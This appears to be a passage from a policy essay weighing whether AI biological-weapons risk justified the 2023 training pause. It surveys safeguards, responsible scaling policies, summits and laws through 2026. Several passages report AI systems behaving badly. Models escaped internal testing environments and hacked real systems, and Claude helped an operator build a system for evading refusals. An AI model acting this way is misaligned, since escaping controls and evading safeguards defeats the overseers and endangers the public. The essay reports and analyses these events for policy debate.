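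The cases therefore do little to confirm Amodei's forecast of a wider range of attackers, because they involve trained scientists with laboratories and government money, who were already in that range. If anything, the cases fit the view of the specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted, who expected well-funded states to gain the most.

None of the five cases was an attack, and the number of attacks would be a poor test of the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small groups carry out a biological attack once every 20 years on average, and that AI triples the rate. The chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 95% to 86%, so one such year would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. After an attack, investigators would have to find the attackers' conversations with AI to know whether it had helped, and a model with open weights running on someone's own computer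 might leave no record with any company. In September 2025, Anthropic itself placed AI and biological risk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

### Do developers gain from such warnings?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology he was warning about. By warning that its product could soon help people make weapons, a company also tells investors and governments that the product is powerful. The warning can also help the company argue for rules that suit it. In 2023, Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one, and for tighter control over the supply of advanced chips. He also said that dangerous people could use powerful open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's, to get around the precautions of responsible companies.

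He told the senators why he was building AI if he thought it so dangerous. He said its benefits could be profound, that stopping in the United States would hand the technology to adversaries, and that a company at the frontier was well placed to develop safety methods and see dangers coming. These may all be good reasons, but each also supports Anthropic's business.

The timing of the September report gave critics another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in looking vigilant. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. Two days earlier, one of its researchers had announced his resignation, saying that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

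The main reply is that the developers have accepted expense and embarrassment. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions, which annoys the biologists who pay for the product. Restricting a wide range of biological research on Fable 5 presumably lost the company some of their business. The September report also included embarrassing details that a company interested only in publicity could have left out, including how quickly a banned operator returned and how Claude had helped build the system for avoiding refusals.

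The costs are real, but Anthropic described the extra computing as only "moderate", and a company might pay that much for a reputation for safety. Anthropic's acceptance of these costs is decent evidence that it believes its warnings, and weaker evidence that the warnings are correct. A developer also has a financial reason to declare its model harmless, because it can then sell the model without expensive safeguards. A critic who distrusts every alarming rating should therefore distrust the reassuring ones as well.

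Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but complained that no US policy required developers to test frontier models for such dangers. This makes the question harder to resolve, because the public depended on what a company with a stake in the results chose to look for and disclose.

The suspicion is most reasonable about the 2023 study, because Amodei asked senators to act on results that the public still can't see. Anthropic could probably now publish how often its 2023 model gave correct expert-level answers, without releasing the questions, and run the same test on its current models. That would show how far the trend behind the forecast continued.

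## Did the weapons risk justify a pause?

Even a correct forecast of danger would not by itself have justified a pause. The danger of AI-assisted weapons supports a halt in training larger models only if five claims hold:

1. The next models would give people real help with a weapon, beyond what they could already get elsewhere.
2. Companies would not have adequate safeguards ready when those models came out.
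3. Companies and governments would use the pause to build the missing safeguards.
4. The pause would cover enough developers, for long enough, to make a difference.
5. The pause would cost less than the harm it prevented.

Someone who gave each of the five claims a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give only a 17% chance that all five are true. That could still justify a pause if the possible harm was enormous and the pause had only minor drawbacks, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth claim.

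### Which models would a pause have delayed?

The six-month pause the Future of Life Institute wanted would have ended in autumn 2023. In the controlled trials, chatbots of that generation gave people little or no measurable help, and the biggest gain in written planning came from a model released in May 2025.

The six-month pause might have delayed hardly any models. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate about pausing, that most people expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

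Nobody had the trial results in March 2023. People had OpenAI's rough comparison of GPT-4 with search engines and the story of the drug-discovery software, and they could learn little about GPT-4's successors from either. That was a good reason to test the successors before releasing them, but a weak reason not to train them, because they had to be trained before anyone could test them.

Zuckerberg's objection that the information is already on the internet was also a stronger argument against a pause in 2023 than it would be now, because models have since become better at explaining that information and correcting a beginner's mistakes.

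### What would people have done with the time?

Amodei returned to the subject in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the question was always what people would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control more powerful systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026, by contrast, full of useful lessons.

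Amodei's argument is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. It doesn't mention weapons, and it is much weaker when applied to them. People could have done plenty of useful work on misuse in 2023 without a more powerful model. Researchers could have run the controlled trials that the field lacked, AI companies could have built better filters, and DNA companies could have improved their screening.

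But most of that work takes longer than six months. The update to DNA screening took ten months, and the government's nuclear tests of Claude took a year. Companies kept training new models during both. A pause would have helped only if the safeguards would otherwise have come too late.

Safeguards did not at first come too late at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both strengthened theirs in 2025 before they had firm evidence of danger. The situation looked worse by late 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The claim that safeguards would not be ready was therefore a better argument for delay in 2026 than in 2023, although it has always been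 a good argument about models with open weights.

Amodei (2026) had also complained in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that some of the least sensible voices in the debate of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He did not say there whether he meant the pause letter. He has an obvious interest in the view that companies like his were right not to pause in 2023, but the evidence published that year on biological weapons was indeed thin.

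### Why six months, and when to resume?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, questioned the letter in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked the signatories why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio and the internet. He also asked people who had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier how they could now call it a threat to humanity.

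A friend who had signed the letter gave Aaronson one reason for a six-month pause. Researchers had been writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 came out and made their work obsolete, and they didn't want the same thing to happen with GPT-5. Research on weapons risk has this problem too. By the time researchers published the largest laboratory trial with novices, companies had replaced the chatbots it tested.

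Aaronson thought one group, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted to shut down large training runs entirely. His followers would reply that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it could come to stand above people as people stand above orangutans. They would call a six-month pause far too short but better than nothing, and say it will be safe to resume when researchers understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. They would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive.

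These answers concern AI systems that act against people, so someone worried about weapons would need different ones. They could say a pause should last until safeguards are built and tested, which, judging by the record so far, would take a year or more. The pause could end when skilled testers fail to get dangerous help from a protected model, or when a large trial shows that people who use the model do no better than people who don't. This condition is demanding, but companies can meet it, whereas nobody yet knows how to produce the mathematical explanation that Yudkowsky's side wants.

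The question about mocking GPT is awkward for some critics of AI, because a chatbot that keeps making mistakes also gives poor advice about weapons. OpenAI's testers found this weakness in GPT-4.

Aaronson wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. That would be a sensible threshold for most technologies, but it could allow great harm in the case of biological weapons, because the first tragedy might be a pandemic.

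### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The question about the printing press is the hardest for someone worried about weapons, because almost any advance in chemistry or biology might help somebody make one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a general answer in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, standing for technologies that were helpful or had mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black one mainly through luck.

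In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physics is slightly different, and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion at home with ordinary materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to do it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. In the real world, the difficulty of getting fissile material prevents this, but that difficulty is a matter of luck. Bostrom suggested that biology might one day provide a comparably easy means of mass destruction.

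His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He called this an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" offers the best philosophical support for the misuse argument, because it gives people a reason to act before they have proof. It also answers Aaronson's comparison with the printing press. The press never let one person in ten million kill a city, so a rule against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would not have stopped it.

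The first objection is that AI-assisted biology is far from the thought experiment. Suppose 10,000 specialists could make a dangerous biological weapon, and one person in ten million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the desire is 0.001, so there is probably nobody. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one. These figures are made up, and they assume that specialists are as likely as anyone else to want to make such a weapon. They show why Bostrom's argument can hold even if not everybody can make a weapon, though it does need AI to multiply the number of people who can. The laboratory trial of 2025 found no such effect among novices.

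Another objection concerns how a pause would be enforced. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, quoted Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag". Everyone would have to wear this device around the neck, and its cameras and microphones would send everything to a monitoring centre. Barnett thought a very long pause on AI would probably need a similar police state eventually, because training a powerful model keeps getting cheaper. He agreed that a global police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but he wanted strong evidence of the catastrophe first and did not think anyone had provided it. Bostrom was describing what it might take to survive a black ball, and he acknowledged that building such a system could itself make tyranny more likely.

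Some inventions make others less dangerous, such as vaccines and better ways of detecting disease. Bostrom accepted this and preferred slowing the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones. His position supports restricting particular biological tools and data much more strongly than it supports halting general-purpose models, which people use for both attack and defence. Dangerous technologies could still be invented after a six-month pause, so the pause helps only if people use the time to protect themselves.

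### Two halts in biology

Supporters of a pause could point out that biologists had stopped dangerous work before. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the most famous case. In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but other scientists persuaded him not to, because the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory. In 1974, a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on certain experiments of this kind. Many biologists disagreed but complied. In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium.

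The Future of Life Institute credited the Asilomar conference with rules that let researchers work safely and led to huge progress in biotechnology. The comparison makes the proposed six-month pause look less arbitrary, because the conference took place only about seven months after the committee's request for a halt. It also suggests that a voluntary halt can work even when many people in the field dislike it.

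But Berg's committee asked biologists to stop a few kinds of experiment and carry on with everything else. The AI equivalent would be to stop training models on the most dangerous data about pathogens, which is close to what Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026. The pause letter would have stopped the training of every model above a certain power, whatever its purpose, and left specialised biological tools alone. Biologists in 1974 also depended largely on public grants and academic journals, and they had no competitors about to sell the same product.

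The moratorium's backers were worried about accidents, and it did little to protect against weapons. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme took up genetic engineering in the same decade.

The second precedent is closer to weapons. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on viruses while it considered the risks. The halt was partly about misuse, since the research could have given an attacker useful knowledge as well as caused an accident. In 2017, the government lifted the halt and began reviewing such projects individually. The halt worked because the government was paying for the experiments. Governments don't fund the training of frontier models, so to pause it they would have to pass a law or persuade the companies.

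Barnett listed both halts as examples of moratoriums that ended quickly, although three years is a long time in AI. He contrasted them with temporary halts that became permanent. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty five years later, and Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011 became a complete phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Precedents can therefore be cited both to support a pause and to support the fear that nobody would be able to end it.

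### Five positions in September 2023

The fullest public debate about pausing took place that September on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous. Alexander sorted their views into five positions, which the table summarises.

| Position | When training stops | When it resumes | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
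| Simple pause | Immediately | After six months or another fixed period | Nobody |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Before rivals catch up | An anonymous researcher at a large AI lab |
| Regulatory pause | Immediately | Once a regulator can check new models | David Manheim |
| Total stop | Immediately | Perhaps not for decades | Rob Bensinger |
| No pause | Never | Does not apply | Nora Belrose |

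The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counted more than 30,000 signatures on the institute's letter after a year. According to Alexander, people had signed it as a compromise to show support for some other position. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted countries and international corporations to agree to pause large training runs, and thought they must not delay.

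Most of the arguments Alexander reported were about AI systems escaping human control. If the concern is weapons instead, the surgical pause makes the most sense, because developers can test for dangerous abilities and stop when they find them. A month later, Bengio and colleagues asked governments to prepare for something similar. Knowing when to stop is hard. In 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could tell whether its latest model had crossed the threshold for giving novices serious help. The pause would therefore have to begin when a company can no longer rule out the danger, and companies would have to leave a margin for error.

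The most common objection to any pause is that rivals would continue. Alexander argued that if China is two years behind, the United States can pause for just under two years without losing its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so one company pausing alone could delay progress by only a few months. Belrose warned that a pause would also push work into secret labs and countries that care less about safety. This would be a serious drawback for weapons risk, since models built there would probably have weaker safeguards.

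The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may well be true, but it was also too short to build most of the safeguards, and a pause long enough for that would have given rivals more time to catch up. Manheim gave a better reply on the Forum, arguing that treaties often do some good without working perfectly and citing arms limitation and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. His opponent Gerald Monroe said that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway. Both were right, and a partial treaty could still have reduced the number of companies offering dangerous models. It would have done less to stop governments that want weapons and can train their own models.

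The institute said that its pause would not affect systems already on the market, so anyone who wanted help from GPT-4 or an open model could still have it. Supporters could answer that these models were weaker than the ones a pause would prevent, but that depends on computing power being a good measure of ability. Barnett cited an estimate that AI systems that process images need half as much computing every nine months to reach the same level of performance. If language models improved at the same rate, a developer who stayed within GPT-4's computing budget would do as well as if it had 1.6 times as much computing after six months, and 16 times as much after three years. A long pause would therefore need a computing limit that kept falling, and the regulator would soon be supervising many more developers than the "very small pool" the institute had in mind.

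Chips keep improving during a pause, so companies could make a sudden leap in capability when it ends. This also worries people who study misuse, because testers would have no experience with the intermediate models. Over six months, though, the effect might be small. Barnett estimated that the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, or fallen by only 11% to 16% every six months. The leap might be somewhat bigger, since companies could also buy more chips during the pause.

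### Medicine, biodefence and more precise controls

A pause would delay AI's benefits even if everyone complied with it. Barnett argued that AI could speed up cures for disease and make people far richer, so a long pause would deprive people alive now of enormous benefits. The same models could also help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, which would make a biological attack less deadly.

Whether the risk justified a pause depended heavily on numbers that nobody had, as a rough calculation shows. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, less than 2% of the world's total, each day of delay means about 2,700 more deaths. If a pause removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that killed ten million people, it would save 1,000 lives on average, fewer than one day's delay would lose. If it removed a 1 in 100 chance, it would save 100,000 on average, which would justify a delay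 of about five weeks. Nobody could determine from the evidence published in 2023 which of these probabilities was closer to the truth.

A six-month pause in training also would not necessarily have delayed medical progress by six months. Researchers could have kept using and learning from GPT-4 and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Both the drawbacks and the benefits of the institute's proposed pause were probably modest.

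People who give great weight to future generations reach a different result. According to Barnett, Bostrom had once argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejected several of that argument's assumptions, including that people alive now are replaceable. A more basic problem with applying the calculation to weapons is that it covers only attacks that could end humanity, and nearly all the evidence about chatbots concerns far less deadly attacks.

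Alexander thought the weapons risk was a reason not to pause for too long. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But if people never built advanced AI, he put the chance of extinction or a slide into social collapse within a century at more than 50%. He thought synthetic biology was the most likely way for humanity to kill itself. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses. Both figures are guesses, and the 50% covers much more than weapons. The argument also depends on AI being better at preventing attacks than at helping with them, which nobody has shown.

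Controls on materials and DNA orders offer protection while imposing a much smaller burden than a halt to all large training runs, and they also stop attackers who don't use AI. If the aim is to prevent biological attacks, such a halt seems a poor place to start.

A supporter of the pause can reply that these controls have gaps, that closing them requires new laws, and that a pause would give governments time to pass them. But governments made little progress in the more than three years after the letter, and in June 2026 most DNA screening was still voluntary. They lacked political will more than time. The Future of Life Institute hoped that its call for a pause would "help channel the political will", which was a better argument for making the call than for pausing for six months. But Henry Kautz, commenting on Aaronson's post, feared that government intervention would get out of control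 and lead to years of cuts in American and European AI research while China kept going.

### Pausing release or pausing training

Attackers can't misuse a model they can't access, so a developer can prevent most misuse by keeping a new model private until its safeguards are ready. In the meantime, the developer can test those safeguards on the finished model. Halting training also prevents misuse, but it leaves no model to test, so nobody can find out how dangerous the model would have been or whether the safeguards would have worked.

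Loss of control is different, because an AI system might do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Delaying the models' public release would not have prevented this. People who fear loss of control therefore have good reason to want limits on training and on how companies use models internally.

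Amodei (2026) drew much the same distinction in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a system, he wrote, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

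By then, Anthropic had held back the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved. Separately, Lotz reports, it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The two delays are easy to confuse, and Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without its safeguards, so a company that can't protect its weights has a reason not to train the model at all. Employees might misuse a private model. A competitor might publish the weights of an equally capable model, and then the first company's restraint would achieve little. Someone worried only about weapons might therefore sometimes support a halt in training, but they would need to show that security was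 too weak or that open release was coming. Neither claim was part of the case for the 2023 pause.

The March letter asked companies to stop training new models but allowed them to keep selling the ones they had. To reduce the weapons risk, it would have made more sense to let companies train new models but not release them or publish their weights until outside testers had checked them. The weapons risk alone did not justify the proposed pause, because the pause targeted the wrong activity and the evidence in 2023 was too weak to support such a broad measure. The fear of losing control of AI, which was the institute's main reason for the pause, might still have justified it.

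That fear is also behind the strongest recent calls for a pause. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. He thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow.

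Lifland's group also modeled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. Delaying the release of a finished AI model by six weeks would keep its capabilities from attackers for the full six weeks, provided nobody stole it and no competitor released one as good.

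## What was done in place of a general pause?

On 30 October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful models, partly because such models might help people make weapons, but he did not tell companies to stop training models.

The October order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, a worry that took up one sentence of the Future of Life Institute's April brief. The other two examples are powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control.

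A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order did not name a baseline for judging biological risk. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, asked what framework experts would use to judge that risk with and without AI tools. Nobody had a good answer in 2023, when the first controlled trials were still unpublished.

Testing whether a model lowers a barrier takes months, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that, so the order, like the pause letter, mainly concerned GPT-4's successors. For models trained mostly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably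 because biological design tools need far less computing power than chatbots.

The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in a million seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or about 12 days, and the biological threshold in 17 minutes. A cluster a thousand times smaller, which a well-funded university might own, could reach the biological threshold in 12 days. The order therefore covered some specialised tools that the pause letter would not have covered.

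Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's weights, and the results of their red-teaming. At first, the results had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop and use biological weapons. Companies did not have to withhold a model if the results were bad.

Biden also ordered several studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to advise on regulating the training and release of risky models. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies study that appeared in 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The Commerce Department had to consult the public on open weights, and in July 2024 it recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting open release for the time being.

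President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement after less than 15 months. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order as one of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

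### Screening DNA orders

Biden's order also gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework encouraging companies that make DNA to screen their orders and customers. The office also had to set up ways to identify dangerous sequences and report suspicious activity.

The framework was voluntary, but the order told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require their grant holders to buy DNA only from companies that followed it. The government had also used its control over funding in its 2014 halt to gain-of-function research. Funding conditions work on universities, but a private buyer with no federal grant can still go to a company that doesn't screen. The order also told Homeland Security to stress-test the screening and report on it every year, which might have uncovered the weakness that Wittmann and colleagues later found.

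The science office published the framework in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump ordered it to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order kept the link to research funding and called for stronger enforcement. More than a year later, as Microsoft noted, most screening was still voluntary. Presidents from both parties had endorsed screening by then, so the slow progress is hard to blame on a dispute about AI.

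### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed his order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China both supported the summit's joint statement. A summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields where the signatories thought frontier models might pose substantial risks.

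In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but it does not commit anyone to a pause, a test or a report. Ten countries and several leading companies went a little further in a separate paper, which set out a broad framework for testing the next generation of models.

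The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a commitment closer to a pause. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes their promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the commitment to halt.

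The promise covered development as well as release, so on paper it was as broad as the pause letter. But the companies had not yet set their thresholds, and a company that set its threshold high enough could keep the promise without ever stopping. The companies were to set them before the following summit, in early 2025, with advice from governments and others. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries meanwhile agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, including for help with biological and chemical weapons.

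### Conditional pauses inside companies

Anthropic had published the best-known plan of this kind in September 2023, before either summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and safeguard requirements. The models of 2023 were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. If a model reached level 3 in testing before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic would withhold it and stop training more powerful models until the safeguards were ready.

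The tests had to give early warning because a model can gain abilities between tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute that a dangerous model would need. A model just below the threshold could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks.

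A conditional pause addresses two of the questions Aaronson asked the signatories of the pause letter. It begins when a model reaches the threshold and ends when the safeguards are ready, so nobody has to defend a figure like six months. But the company writes the test, grades it, and can change the policy. In one revision, for instance, Anthropic promised to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be good science, but it also allows the company to move the threshold just as a model reaches it.

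In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the policy's first real test. The level 3 safeguards were ready, so the policy did not require a pause. The policy's supporters can reasonably call that a success, since its purpose was to have the safeguards in place on time.

Critics noticed that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which is quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic updated its policy eight days before releasing Opus 4, and the new version still did not publicly define ASL-4. The company had named some of the next capability thresholds but had not settled the matching safeguards. This mattered less for Opus 4 than for its successors, because Anthropic could not show that it was ready for the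 next level until it had decided what that level required.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others kept going, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also thought the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

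The first argument is stronger for loss of control than for weapons. If a rival is about to build an AI system that nobody can control, one company's pause protects no one. But an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs a model that is both capable and poorly protected. Each company that holds such a model back leaves the attacker fewer options, at least until a rival releases one as good. The second argument fits the tentative ratings of 2025, but the 2023 policy was designed to trigger early because tests are uncertain.

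Anthropic was still losing support over the decision at the end of the year. In November, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organised another statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, citing the February decision as one reason. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that rivals might copy Anthropic's good practices, but thought its standard was "still woefully inadequate" and that its example also encouraged them to race.

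Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and also downgraded a verdict from its February report. The danger was probably low, because the contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them. But a policy that lets a company release a model once its safeguards are ready depends on somebody checking that they are running.

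### What the law requires

California was the first state to write the misuse argument into a law on frontier models. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including one in which a model gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. Legislators made Zuckerberg's point about the internet part of the test, but they did not accept that it eliminated the danger.

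Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for identifying and responding to dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not set a capability threshold or require a company to stop when a model reaches one. California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, but the law doesn't require the company to make that promise. The risk of a fine makes such promises more credible, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

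New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits are the bigger change, because until then companies can largely attest to their own compliance.

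The European Union goes furthest towards a conditional pause. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's general one, and GPT-4 would have exceeded it. Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks, including CBRN attacks, and the code covers both dangers that Sandbrink distinguished, lower barriers for attackers and greater harm from an attack.

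Companies that sign the code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks, which can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. The company makes the first judgement, but it has to explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

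Biden's order had named both weapons and hacking as dangers, but the US government has since paid more attention to hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, the government asks developers for up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review is voluntary, and a classified test of a model's cyber abilities determines which models it covers, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

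According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government stopped a model, which nobody managed to do in 2023, but it restricted access rather than training, and its concern was cyberattacks.

### November 2026

Anthropic's own delays in late 2026 came closer to a pause than anything the federal orders required. The company held back the general release of new frontier models and postponed a training run. Johnson reports that it had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

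Only the hold on release could concern weapons. Amodei announced it on 30 November in the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he mentioned only "misuse classifiers" and did not name the kind of misuse. His examples of misuse earlier in the essay were a cyberattack and a biological weapon, so either or both could have been the reason. Attackers were already using AI against real organisations that autumn, which suggests hacking, but the restrictions on Fable 5 show that Anthropic was also worried about biology. The hold is good evidence that a company will delay sales because its filters aren't ready, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had found a new danger from biological weapons.

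Anthropic made this decision nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, so a company can evidently hold a model back without having promised to. But without a promise, nobody outside the company could have counted on it, and Anthropic can end the hold whenever it decides that the classifiers are good enough.

The training delay was mainly about alignment and the security of the model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow.

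It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Shares can rise on a given morning for many reasons, but investors plainly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

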